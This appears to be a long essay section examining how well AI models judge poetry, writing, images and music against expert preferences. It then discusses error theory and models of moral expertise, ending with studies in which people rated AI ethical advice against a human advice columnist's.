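AI models can beat untrained people at predicting the taste of literary editors. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, used 90 poems in three groups of 30. The top group came from the magazine *Poetry*, the middle group from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and the bottom group from a beginners' web forum. In an earlier study, untrained people had tended to rank the poems from lower venues higher, with a correlation of −0.33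 between their order and the order of the venues. The correlation was 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

The correct answers here depend on where each poem appeared, so the models may have learned what *Poetry* publishes, and some of the poems may have been in their training data. Still, an editor's choice is a reasonable proxy for an experienced reader's judgment, and the untrained readers scored poorly by that standard.

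Models did much worse on the test in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper from ByteDance's Seed team and M-A-P. The test, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of AI-written pieces in English and Chinese. The researchers removed pieces with factual or grammatical errors and kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which piece was better. Fourteen general-purpose models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, picked the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. The best of them scored 68.7% in English. But the near-chance average was not a limit on what AI could do, because a much smaller model trained to reason about a pair before choosing scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

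Newer models score far higher on another benchmark, also called TasteBench, but it is too easy to show much. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, paired good and bad examples of posters, brands, books and technical designs. Five models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the experts on 94.8% to 97.2% of the 250 pairs, but the three experts had been unanimous on 247 of them. The better item came first in 95.6% of the original pairs, so always choosing the first item would have matched the models. Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing, and every model still got every pair outside the visual category right. They recommend treating a category with perfect scores as unmeasured, not as solved. The pairs resemble Hume's comparison of Milton with Ogilby, on which he thought nobody could seriously disagree.

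On harder visual tests the results are mixed:

- Feng, Li and colleagues, in *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, had models and experts compare artworks, photographs and illustrations. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 26.5% and the experts 68.9%.
- In *AesCanvas* (2026), the best models were right up to 91.7% of the time about whether an image suited its purpose, and newer models beat older ones from the same family.
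- In *AUV-Bench* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed moderately with professional designers about interfaces. They could often tell which version of an interface the researchers had spoiled, but even the best gave a fully correct diagnosis only 24.7% of the time.

Several older results no longer describe the best systems. The poetry models date from 2024, and newer versions have replaced the models that did so badly on WritingPreferenceBench. The trained readers who disliked AI prose were also judging old models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and fine-tuning one of those models reversed the dislike. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, a paper from August 2026, found that AI scores for human-written stories barely tracked people's scores, with a correlation of 0.01 for surprise.

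### AI judges who disagree

People increasingly use one AI model to judge another's work, and the choice of judge can decide the result. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for criticism. Four AI judges compared a person's critique of a photo with a model's and chose the more useful one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the model's critique.

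| Critiques by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 38 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95 | 78 | 73 | 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 84 | 79 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 85 |

The judges GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 gave opposite verdicts on the same critiques by the top two small models. Ghiasvand and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own style, which many small models learned from its outputs. The disagreement matters less for the strongest models, because all four judges preferred critiques by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 to those written by people. But no photographer took part in the comparison, and limiting the models to 30–60 words lowered every judge's preference for their critiques.

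The judges agreed much more when asked how similar two critiques were in substance. On 98% of pairs, any two judges' ratings were within one point on a five-point scale. They seem to have noticed the same things but valued them differently, as when two people both taste iron in a wine and only one dislikes it.

In *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues had models rank the songs and music videos of 14 K-pop girl groups and measured how far the models agreed with one another, without a human answer key. Models that watched the videos without sound agreed fairly well, with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, between 0.47 and 0.77 depending on the group. Models that only heard the songs agreed less, with W between 0.14 and 0.43.

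The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because W can't get very low when there are few judges. With m judges, the average correlation between two of them is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For the 28 versions of the video models, this average is 0.45 to 0.76, and for the six versions of the audio models, which judged songs, it is −0.04 to 0.31. For some groups, two audio models agreed no more than they would by chance. The video models' agreement isn't clear evidence of good taste, since the 28 versions came from only five families and may have learned the same preferences from similar data.

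### Practice, comparison and prejudice

Three of Hume's marks of a true judge can be checked against this evidence. One is practice. AI models have had more of it than any critic, if reading counts, but the kind of practice seems to matter. The small model that did so well on WritingPreferenceBench had trained at judging. In *AesCanvas*, models that specialised in rating the beauty of images had practised on a narrower question, and they were right less than 30% of the time about whether an image suited its purpose, because they accepted far too many.

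Comparing works helps both human and AI critics. Feng and colleagues found that eight experts agreed more when they ranked images directly than when the researchers derived rankings from the experts' scores for individual images. Claude 3 Opus sorted poems better in sets of 15 (0.87) than one at a time (0.57), though some of the gain came from averaging over many sets.

The models do worst on freedom from prejudice. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 score 30 passages, from the openings of famous novels to anonymous forum posts. In its written reasoning, the model identified the author or work for six of them. These included four of the five literary passages, and those four averaged 9.5 out of 10. The fifth, by James Baldwin, got 8. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but fame is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

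Human critics have a similar weakness, and the usual remedy is to hide the author's name. In 1975 the writer Chuck Ross retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, a winner of the National Book Award, and submitted it under a false name. Houghton Mifflin praised the style but rejected the book, and its editors evidently didn't recognise it. A model trained on *Steps* might recognise it, and then hiding the author's name would not make the model impartial.

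### Whether a critic must feel

All these tests score AI critics by how well they match people or one another. But even a model that matched the best critics perfectly would not be a true judge on Hume's definition if it felt nothing, because his critic feels pleasure at the beauties she notices. Nobody knows whether AI models feel anything.

The best-known form of the objection to such a critic is the Acquaintance Principle, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim set out in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. It holds that a judgment of a work's value has to rest on first-hand experience of the work. Frank Sibley had argued earlier that no neutral description of a vase, however complete, guarantees that the vase is graceful, and that a person has to see the grace. On these views, a model that predicts that practised readers would love Jane's novel is like someone who has only read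 the reviews.

Others separate judging a work from experiencing it. Malcolm Budd argued in 2003 that people can learn from a reliable witness that a work is beautiful, although they can't appreciate its beauty without experiencing it. Noël Carroll, in *On Criticism* (2009), distinguishes evaluating a work from liking it, and bases evaluation on reasons about what the artist was trying to do and how far the artist succeeded. A theatre critic who is sick of farces can still recognise a very good one. These philosophers were writing about people, but Carroll's view leaves more room for machine critics than Wollheim's does.

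Carroll's critic has presumably enjoyed a farce at some time, though, while a machine that feels nothing never has. Food shows this difference most clearly. On the food benchmark, the best model, which cannot taste, predicted which of two products the panel would rank higher 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median panelist. An instrument could also detect iron in Sancho's barrel more reliably than his kinsmen did. But whether iron spoils the wine depends on the people who drink it, so measuring the iron more precisely can't settle that.

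A system without feelings can be a very good guide to taste, much as a pollster can forecast an election better than any voter, though the forecast doesn't count as a vote. If "Jane's novel is good" means that practised and fair-minded readers would enjoy it, a model with a good record can be right about this when a reader like Anna is wrong, and Jane would be sensible to listen to it. But the model's verdict would only be evidence of the standard, while the responses of readers like Anna, when they are fair, help to set it.

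The difference would matter most for a new kind of book. Ariosto's interruptions broke the rules that critics had drawn from earlier poems, and a system that had learned only from those poems might well have rated him poorly. Perhaps a better system would have predicted that readers would enjoy him, but nobody could have known the prediction was right until they did.

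## Which model fits moral judgment after error theory

Readers eventually showed that the interruptions in Ariosto's poem were not a fault. If there are no objective moral facts, it is harder to see what could show that a moral verdict was right. What a moral expert can still be right about depends on how much error theory denies, and philosophers disagree about that even when they are reading the same book by Mackie.

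### What Mackie left standing

After arguing in *Ethics* that there are no objective values, Mackie defends moral views of his own, such as that patriotism may have outlived its usefulness as a virtue. The philosopher Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God doesn't exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. Berker thinks the joke doesn't apply to Mackie, who by Berker's count says forty-six times that there are no *objective* values, and never that there are no moral values. In a book he finished just before his death in 1981, Mackie called his view "an adequate reply to nihilism about value". On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist but depend on human concerns.

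Moberger works out what a moral judgment free of error would look like. Mackie thought of morality as an institution, a social practice whose members follow certain rules and press one another to follow them. A sociologist can report that this institution has a rule against stealing. A member who says "stealing is wrong" can report the same rule and also express her support for it. Neither has to claim that the rule belongs to the nature of things. Moberger thinks that, for Mackie, most people do claim this, so most moral judgments are false, but that people could stop claiming it and still make moral judgments.

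Ridge calls this pruning and compares it to what a sensible person does with the word "lucky". Some people who call a gambler lucky mean that he will probably keep winning, which is a mistake. Others mean only that he has won more often than anyone should have expected, and they may be right. A person can give up the mistaken use without inventing a new word.

The best evidence against these readings is a passage in which Mackie says that the assumption of objective values has entered the "basic, conventional meanings of moral terms". Lossau (2022), in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, points out that an earlier book by Mackie used "basic meaning" for what has to be the case for a sentence to be true. If he meant the same here, "stealing is wrong" can't be true unless there are objective values. Lossau still concludes that Mackie only leaned towards rejecting all moral truths and took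 no position, because his argument didn't require one. This is probably the safest reading of the book, though it leaves the expert's position unsettled.

Later error theorists have been less cautious. Dines (2023), in *Ethics Without Errors*, explains Richard Joyce's argument by comparing it to the Polynesian idea of tapu. Something is tapu if it carries a kind of pollution that people catch by contact and a ritual can remove. Nothing carries such pollution, so nothing is tapu. Joyce similarly argues that a moral obligation would have to give people reasons that hold whatever they want and whatever any institution demands. He concludes that there are no moral obligations because there are no such reasons.

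A false belief about something doesn't always show that the thing doesn't exist. People once believed that water was an element, but when chemists proved them wrong, nobody concluded that water didn't exist. So Joyce's argument works only if objective authority matters to morality as pollution matters to tapu. The philosopher Stephen Finlay denies this. He thinks that moral claims are relative to standards that speakers usually leave unstated. Joyce called this interpretation of morality implausible, and Finlay defends his criticism in *Errors upon Errors* (2010).

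Two other error theorists go at least as far as Joyce. Jonas Olson defends what he calls a standard error theory, on which all moral judgments are untrue, according to *Moral Error Theory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Bart Streumer extends the theory to every claim about what people ought to do or believe. He argues that if normative properties existed, they would have to be identical to descriptive properties, but that this is impossible. On his view, even "people ought to replace morality with something better" is false.

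If Joyce or Olson is right, an expert can't make true judgments about what is right or wrong, but could still be good at whatever people replace morality with. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism*, Joyce suggests that people should treat morality as make-believe, because the pretence would help them resist temptation. An expert would then know what is wrong within the pretence. Lillehammer (2004), in *Moral Error Theory*, doubts that pretence could motivate large sacrifices. People will happily cook paella or wash dishes for a game, but morality sometimes calls for giving up the work of a lifetime, and few people would do that for something they knew to be make-believe.

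### Good moral advice

Strict error theorists also have to explain why some people give better moral advice than others. A woman who can't decide whether to speak out at a meeting might ask a friend who knows the office well and has nothing to gain either way. The friend may know more about what speaking out would do to the woman's career. The friend may also have a clearer view of how much loyalty should count against honesty in such a case, and may see that the woman is making excuses.

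Lillehammer, in *A Distinction Without a Difference?*, argues that any theory of morality must allow for good advice of this kind. His argument assumes only that some ways of dealing with moral uncertainty are better than others and that some people are well placed to help, not that anyone knows the right answer about the meeting. He thinks a theory on which every moral claim is false must count the friend's insight as a mistake, and so fails to describe what happened.

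An error theorist might say that the advice was good because it served the woman's interests. Lillehammer answers that this is sometimes true, but that asking what is right is different from asking what serves one's interests. Or the error theorist might say that the advice was correct only within the fiction of morality. Lillehammer's reply is close to McPherson and Plunkett's objection to Wodak: some people really are very bad at Scrabble, and nobody has to pretend anything to say so. If error theorists call moral claims "false" in some special sense that leaves the friend's advice as good as before, Lillehammer thinks they disagree with him about little more than words.

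The best reply is that advice can be good without being true. A navigator who believes that the sun goes round the earth can still bring a ship home. "You ought to speak out" might be false, as Joyce understands it, and still lead the woman to do something she and her colleagues will be glad of. The falsehood is still substantive. If she didn't care about honesty or her colleagues, and no other aim of hers was at stake, the friend would be mistaken in telling her that she had a reason to speak out anyway.

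Error theorists can also question how much our confidence in such examples proves. Lillehammer's argument resembles G. E. Moore's reply to skeptics about the external world, that he was surer of having hands than of anything in their arguments. Dines sets out a response by Tristram McPherson, who thinks confidence is good evidence only under certain conditions. Giving up belief in the external world would upset nearly everything else a person believes, far more than giving up belief in moral truth would. Hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts that they have hands, but plenty of people who have never read Mackie think morality is nonsense. So certainty that some moral claims are true is weaker evidence than Moore's certainty about his hands.

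I find this convincing as a defence of the strict theory, but it doesn't make good and bad advisers equal. Even Joyce needs some standard by which the friend did better than a fool would have.

### Five questions

Etiquette, games, law and taste each suggest what that standard might be like.

| | Etiquette | Games | Law | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a verdict correct? | What people in the group expect of one another | The rules and, for players, the aim of winning | Statutes, precedents and other sources that officials accept | How practised and fair-minded judges respond |
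| Do hard cases have answers? | Only as far as people share expectations | Nearly always, once the rules are precise | Not always (Hart); nearly always (Dworkin) | Not where good judges differ blamelessly |
| Does the standard cover people who don't care? | Yes, but it may give them no reason to comply | Only while they play | Yes, and officials can force them to comply | It ranks their taste but doesn't require them to improve it |
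| Can people criticize it from inside? | A little, by showing that they misjudge one another's expectations | Yes, by asking whether a rule makes for a good game | Yes, by appealing to higher laws or to principles | Yes, by showing that a rule condemns what pleases |
| How do people check experts? | Against what others expect | By results and measurement | Through argument, appeals and other lawyers | By their practice and fairness, and by what lasts |

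Ordinary moral judgment doesn't match any one of these models. People apply moral rules to those who don't care about them, as they do with etiquette and law. They also want hard cases to have answers, and they expect to be able to say that their whole society is wrong. They have no agreed way to check a moral expert.

### A promise about a house

Ruth's dying mother asked her never to sell the family house, and Ruth promised. Three years later her sister Clare needs an operation that the family can pay for only by selling it. Without the operation, Clare will live, but in constant pain. Ruth wants to sell the house, and she asks an old family friend whether she may.

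If morality is like etiquette, the friend needs to know what people in Ruth's community expect of someone who makes a deathbed promise. Those expectations apply to Ruth even if she has stopped caring about the promise, just as Foot's rule about third-person invitations applies to people who think it silly. The comparison also explains why Ruth might owe her relatives something even if she is right to sell. Woods would say that a guest who walks out on a cruel host has been rude with good reason. Ruth may likewise have good reason to break her promise and still be open to criticism for it, and a tactful friend would tell her to talk to her mother's relatives before she lists the house.

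But if the friend told Ruth that selling would be bad manners, she would think he hadn't understood her. Etiquette has the form of duty but not its seriousness. An error theorist can answer that the seriousness comes from what is at stake. People can live with neighbours who use the wrong fork, but not so easily with neighbours whose word they can't trust. Dines discusses a similar idea in the work of Bernard Williams, who traced obligations to what people need to be able to rely on, such as not being killed and, to some extent, not being lied to. Communities bring up their members to put such things first, and no objective requirement is needed to explain why. This is a good answer, but it explains the seriousness of moral duties by what people need, and etiquette contributes only the form of the rule.

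Etiquette also gives the friend no way to criticize the expectations themselves. Suppose everyone in Ruth's town thinks a daughter must keep such a promise but a son may sell the house. A good judge of the town's manners would have to tell Ruth that she must keep it, though a brother could have sold it. Ruth may well say that this is unfair. To take her complaint seriously, the friend needs some standard other than what the town expects.

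### Promising as a game

Mackie compared promising with chess, since both are institutions with rules that people made. He was answering Searle, who had tried to derive an "ought" from plain facts. Searle argued that if Jones tells Smith, "I promise to pay you five dollars," it follows that Jones has put himself under an obligation, and so that he ought to pay. Mackie replied that this confuses describing an institution, as a sociologist would, with speaking as a member of it. It does follow from the facts that Jones has to pay under the rules of promising, much as a rook can't move diagonally under the rules of chess. But it doesn't follow that anyone has to endorse those rules.

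So on Mackie's account it is true that the rules of promising require Ruth to keep the house, unless they allow her an excuse. A good adviser would know which excuses they allow. Rawls said that a batter can't have a fourth strike just because it would be best this time, and he thought much the same about promises. People would have no use for promising if anyone could get out of a promise by showing that something else would do slightly more good. But he allowed that a person might have a defence if keeping the promise would have extremely severe consequences. The friend should therefore ask whether Clare's pain is severe enough to count as an excuse, not only whether the money would do more good in her hands, which it probably would.

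The view that promises bind because of a shared practice goes back to Hume. Murphy (2025), who has defended it, counts T. M. Scanlon's view among its main rivals. Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on the assurance that one person deliberately gives another, which could exist without any practice of promising. An error theorist will find Hume's view easier to accept because it needs only facts about what people do and want, while Scanlon's needs a principle that it would be wrong to break even where nobody had a practice of promising.

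The comparison with games fails when Ruth asks why she should follow the rules. A chess player can resign, but if Ruth announces that she no longer takes part in promising, her aunt will still say that she broke her word, and Ruth will still want other people to keep theirs. Chess players also agree about what they are trying to do, whereas Ruth doesn't know whether her mother's wish or her sister's comfort should count for more. Lillehammer likewise objects to treating morality as a well-defined fiction because people can reasonably dispute nearly all the ends that morality might serve, including cooperation and benevolence.

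### Law without courts

A friend who reasoned like a lawyer would first ask whether the promise was valid, since Ruth's mother may have pressed her for it when Ruth was in no state to refuse. He would then ask what the promise covered. Selling the house to buy a boat would plainly break it, as driving a car through the park breaks the ban on vehicles. Selling the house to pay for Clare's operation is more like riding the scooter. Ruth's mother never weighed the house against Clare's health, because Clare was well at the time.

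The friend might therefore ask what the promise was for. If her mother wanted both daughters always to have somewhere to go, selling the house to help one of them may be closer to her wish than keeping it while Clare suffers. If she wanted the house to stay in the family for its own sake, it isn't. Courts sometimes reason this way about charities, and redirect a gift to a similar purpose when its original one has become impossible. (The actual law probably wouldn't stop Ruth. If her mother left her the house outright, an informal promise of this kind is unlikely to be an enforceable contract.)

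The friend has more to reason with under the legal model than under any other, and the reasoning is close to how thoughtful people argue about promises. But a lawyer starts from sources such as statutes, and Ruth has none that establish what a deathbed promise covers or whether it outranks a sister's need. Her aunt may think the friend has distinguished the case too cleverly, and no court can decide between them.

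Some religious communities come closer to having a court for moral questions. Under Jewish law, for example, three people can sit as a court and release someone from a vow, sometimes because the person would never have made it if they had foreseen the consequences. This helps people who accept the court's authority, but most moral disputes are between people who share no such court. Those people are in much the same position as Hart's imaginary community with only primary rules.

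It also matters that morality has no legislature. Mackie wanted people to remake morality, and Ridge explains how this could change which moral claims are true. If people stopped encouraging patriotism, "patriotism is a virtue" could go from true to false, just as a change in Scottish law changes what is legally permissible in Scotland. But nobody can change morality by a vote, as the Scottish Parliament can change the law. A moral reformer has to persuade people one at a time, and it may be unclear for decades whether the old rule is still in force.

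### Two good advisers who disagree

Ruth's friend may have learned more from long experience of families than from rules. He notices that Clare has never asked for the money, and he remembers how other people felt years after they sold a parent's house. He would be a worse judge if he hoped to buy the house himself. Experience, close attention, comparison and freedom from bias are among Hume's marks of a good critic, and they describe a wise adviser better than knowledge of any code does.

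Mackie thought the comparison with art would help people accept his view, because they already half believe that beauty is subjective. In a 1969 article that Ridge quotes, Mackie held that a critic who praises a work both suggests that it has certain features and commends it for them. Someone who praises a decision could be doing the same. The friend is better than Ruth at seeing what there is to commend in a decision, though he may be no better at commending it.

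The difficulty comes when Ruth asks a second friend, who is just as experienced and fair. He thinks loyalty to the dead should come first, while the first friend cares more about Clare's pain. On Hume's account, they may differ as a lover of Ovid differs from a lover of Tacitus, and neither is mistaken. But a preference for Tacitus harms nobody, whereas if Ruth follows the second friend, Clare will live in pain and is unlikely to accept that this was a matter of temperament.

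Lillehammer, in *Projection, Indeterminacy and Moral Skepticism*, argues that a question can have several acceptable answers without every answer being acceptable. Two clubs may elect their officers under different rules that work equally well, and a member who insists that only one set of rules can be right is being dogmatic. But some rules would be hopeless for any club. It may be fine to give someone either aspirin or paracetamol, but not every pill in the bottle. Ruth's two friends would agree that she mustn't sell the house secretly or spend the money on herself. Within those limits, perhaps neither selling nor keeping it is uniquely right.

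An error theorist can go further and say that the demand for a single answer was part of the mistake. People argue about morals as if all reasonable people would agree in the end, and the persistence of moral disagreement suggests that they wouldn't. That may be right about truth, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. Even if Ruth's friends never agree, she still has to either sell the house or keep it.

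The test of time is also a much worse guide to morals than to poetry. People in many countries approved of slavery for at least as long as people have admired Homer, but those who suffered most from slavery had little say in whether it lasted. A true judge of morals would have to discount such approval, and so would already need to know whose responses to count.

### Different models for different parts of morality

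These failures are different enough that a mixture of the models might avoid most of them. Mackie's distinction between two senses of "morality", which Ridge discusses, suggests how to combine them. Morality in the narrow sense is a set of constraints that protect other people from one's own inclinations. It works only if a group shares it, and Mackie thought private rules were worthless for this purpose. Morality in the broad sense is whatever principles finally guide a person's choices, and he expected people's ideals to differ.

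The narrow part of morality looks most like law. People want definite rules against violence, theft and fraud, and they reason about exceptions by comparing cases. Promising belongs here too, though it also resembles a game, because the act exists only through the practice. The broad part looks more like taste. Two admirable people can disagree about whether to give up a safe career for painting, and neither has to convince the other. Etiquette fits small signs of respect that depend on local custom, such as how soon Ruth tells her aunt.

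A combination of models fits ordinary moral judgment better than any single model, because it explains why people insist on a verdict about theft but accept variety in ways of life. It also implies that moral experts would be specialists. Someone who is very good at judging what a promise covers might give poor advice on how to break bad news.

The mixture runs into trouble because people often disagree about whether a question belongs to law or to taste. Ruth's aunt thinks that promises to the dead belong to the shared rules, since everyone who makes a last request relies on them. Somebody else may say that the dead can't be harmed, so how far to honour their wishes is a matter of personal ideals. Abortion is a more serious example. The suggestion that each side follow its own convictions assumes that opponents of abortion are wrong, since they think it harms someone whom the shared rules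 ought to protect.

### Choosing between standards

Suppose the friend does his work perfectly. He tells Ruth that the rules of promising give her no excuse, that caring for her sister means selling, and that her neighbours will gossip whatever she does. Ruth may reply that she already knew all this and wants to know which of these things should decide the matter. Gerritsen (2022) describes the general problem. People live under moral rules, manners and laws, and have the impression that they can ignore some of these while others really bear on what they ought to do.

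None of the four fields can explain that difference, because each ranks things only by its own standard. A lawyer can say that a statute overrides a by-law, but can't use the law to show that law matters more than kindness. The rules of chess don't cover whether a player should leave a burning hall.

The problem is especially awkward for Mackie. Ridge points out that, on Mackie's theory, a reason is always relative to some set of requirements. Russian organised crime has a code of conduct, so there are reasons relative to that code too. Yet Mackie plainly believed he was giving readers better reasons to remake morality than a gangster could give them to adopt the thieves' code.

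Ridge's answer starts from Mackie's view that the most basic kind of rationality is doing what will satisfy one's present desires. Nearly everyone cares about their own future, and people do badly without shared rules, so nearly everyone has reason to support some system of morality and to improve it where it serves them poorly. Few people other than thieves have such a reason to support the thieves' code. Ranking morality above the thieves' code in this way doesn't require objective values, and it explains why Mackie's proposals aren't arbitrary.

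It leaves out anyone with opposing desires. Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who wants everyone to be honest but cheats whenever he can do so safely. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, quotes Joyce's reply that knaves tend to misjudge the risk. Because the gain is immediate and the punishment distant, they persuade themselves that a chance is safe when it isn't, and a settled habit of honesty would serve them better. That is probably true of most knaves, but the reply doesn't apply to one who really is safe, as Ruth would be if nobody else had heard her promise. Mackie would then say that she would have to live with her conscience, but someone without much of a conscience would have no such reason to keep the promise.

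Dines thinks that some concerns go deeper than ordinary desires. He draws on David Wiggins's "sphere of the unforsakeable", meaning ends that people hold to as if by second nature and couldn't give up. Dines argues that ethics can't be wholly in error because most people can't do without it. This conclusion is too strong, since people might be unable to give up a false belief. But an error theorist can still use the observation that some concerns go this deep. If nearly everyone cares about being able to trust others and about the safety of their children, standards that protect those things will come near the top of almost anybody's ranking.

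This still doesn't help Ruth much. She wants to honour her mother and she wants Clare to be free of pain, and both concerns may be unforsakeable. If the friend tells her to do whatever best satisfies her desires, he hasn't answered her question, because she is trying to work out which concern matters more to her. He can ask how she would feel in ten years if Clare were still in pain, or remind her of something her mother said, and this may change what she wants. But if Ruth asks which concern *ought* to matter more, whatever she or anyone else cares about, an error theorist has to say that the question has no answer.

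The choice among the four models isn't neutral either, since an adviser who thinks of morality as taste will leave Ruth freer than one who thinks of it as law. David Lewis thought that when nothing perfectly fits our idea of value, it is mainly a matter of temperament whether to say that something else fits well enough. Lillehammer replies that the choice between interpretations can itself be a moral one. If so, people will choose a model of morality partly by the moral views they already hold. This circle need not be vicious, because people can test some of their moral views against others. Similarly, the designers of baseball's automated strike zone relied on what umpires and fans thought a strike looked like, and players then used the zone to correct umpires. But people have no committee to decide when the testing of moral views should stop.

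## What an AI moral expert would have to do under each model

Suppose a mother asks an AI whether she may read her fifteen-year-old son's messages. If it answers that most parents in her country would think it wrong, it has reported a standard, and a survey of parents could show that the report was mistaken. If it only says that she shouldn't, it is harder to know what would show the answer to be mistaken. The answer may still be a report that leaves out its source, or it may be meant as a verdict like those of Hume's true judges, whose shared responses make up the standard of taste.

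An early program called MedEthEx could only report a medical ethicist's judgments. She trained it on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties (respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) bore on it, and said which response was right. The program then worked out a rule that fitted all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the advice of one. If she changed her mind, the program would be out of date, and nobody would take its answer as evidence that her new view was wrong.

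In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object to treating prediction of this kind as moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Error theorists can't accept the whole comparison, because they think there are no moral facts to match the facts of arithmetic. But they can accept that people judge carelessly by their own standards, and that a perfect predictor would do the same.

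### The mother's question under four models

If morality is like etiquette, the AI expert has to know what the people around the mother expect of one another and apply it to her case. We can test this knowledge by comparing its predictions with what those people say, as in the study in which GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour better than any participant did. Its typical failure comes when norms are changing or contested. Some parents think checking a teenager's phone is a duty, and others think it is spying. An average of the two views would match neither group's expectations, and a model trained on older text may describe what parents expected before their children had phones. A good adviser would tell the mother that people disagree, and which of the people she knows are likely to mind.

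On the game model, the expert needs an aim. The mother might say that she wants to keep her son safe, and the AI would look for the best way to do that within the rules she accepts. We could test its advice by its results, such as whether teenagers come to less harm when their parents follow it. The danger is a badly stated aim. If the mother also wants her son to trust her and to learn to look after himself, but doesn't think to say so, the AI might tell her to read everything and never let him out after dark.

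In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) uses games to describe what it would take for an AI system to have its own ethics. Deep Blue won at chess by searching through moves and scoring positions by criteria that people had designed, and few observers thought it understood the game. AlphaGo found strategies that professionals then studied and adopted, so people were more willing to credit it with insight. Lu thinks a system could earn similar credit in ethics if it derived its own principles, intended to follow them and revised them when they conflicted. Lu thinks current language models don't do this.

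The comparison with AlphaGo leaves out that people could tell its strategies were good because it won. If an AI system proposed a moral principle that nobody had thought of, people could ask whether it had reached the principle by itself, but the answer wouldn't show whether the principle was any good.

Under the legal model, the AI has a recorded code to apply. Suppose that when the boy got his phone, the family agreed in writing that his parents would not read his messages unless he was in danger. One can test the system on clear cases, such as a stranger's offer to meet him at night, which counts as danger, or mere curiosity, which doesn't. One can also describe the same facts in different words to see whether its verdict changes. AI models already apply legal rules strictly. But suppose the mother glimpses a message in which her son jokes about skipping lunch every day. The agreement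 doesn't settle whether that is danger, so any answer the system gives is a choice, and it fails her if it presents that choice as a reading of the agreement.

On the taste model there is no code to apply, and a system that predicted what wise parents would say would only be reporting their judgments. To count as a judge itself, it would have to notice what matters in the family's situation, compare it with many others, and be as fair to the son as to the mother. Evaluators would test for those qualities. Whether it would also have to feel something is an open question, as it is for critics. The typical failure is to sound like a good judge without being one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments.

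### Advice that people like

Most of the evidence that AI gives expert moral advice comes from asking people to rate the advice. Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. The 900 participants, recruited online, rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to Scientific American, which reported the study before its publication in 2025.

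Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*) ran a similar comparison with an older model, GPT-4. They noted that some of the columns in the earlier study might have been in GPT-4o's training data, so they chose 20 that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy, as well as business students and members of the public, and none knew who had written which advice.

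The raters found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked the model's advice 57% of the time. The public clearly preferred it (59.6%), but the academics and clergy (55.5%) and the business students (51.3%) were too close to an even split to show a real preference.

A larger experiment with 642 members of the public tested whether people would accept such advice. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same advice without labels and found the AI's more useful in 53.7% of cases. Meincke and colleagues point out that the first group answered a different question from the other two, which may explain part of the jump from 27.4%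 to 46.8%. The gap between the second and third groups is better evidence of how knowing the source affects people's judgments, because only the labels differed.

People would probably welcome advice they rate highly, but high ratings are weak evidence of expertise. Meincke and colleagues admit that their participants judged the substance of the advice and the writing together, and a clear, sympathetic letter can recommend the wrong thing. A patient may also like a doctor who has misread a scan, but that mistake usually shows up later. Nobody in these studies followed the advice, so there were no results to check.

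The value of the ratings also depends on the model of morality. If morality is like etiquette, public opinion is close to being the standard, so the public's approval matters. If it is like law, a popular answer may still misapply the code. If it is like taste, approval counts only when it comes from qualified judges, and the 17 academics and clergy are too few to settle much.

In a few cases, participants preferred the AI less after reading its advice. Most of these were questions that involved little emotion, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear instructions, while the model's advice was more abstract. This suggests that people want a verdict from an adviser, among other things.

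### Tests that look past the verdict

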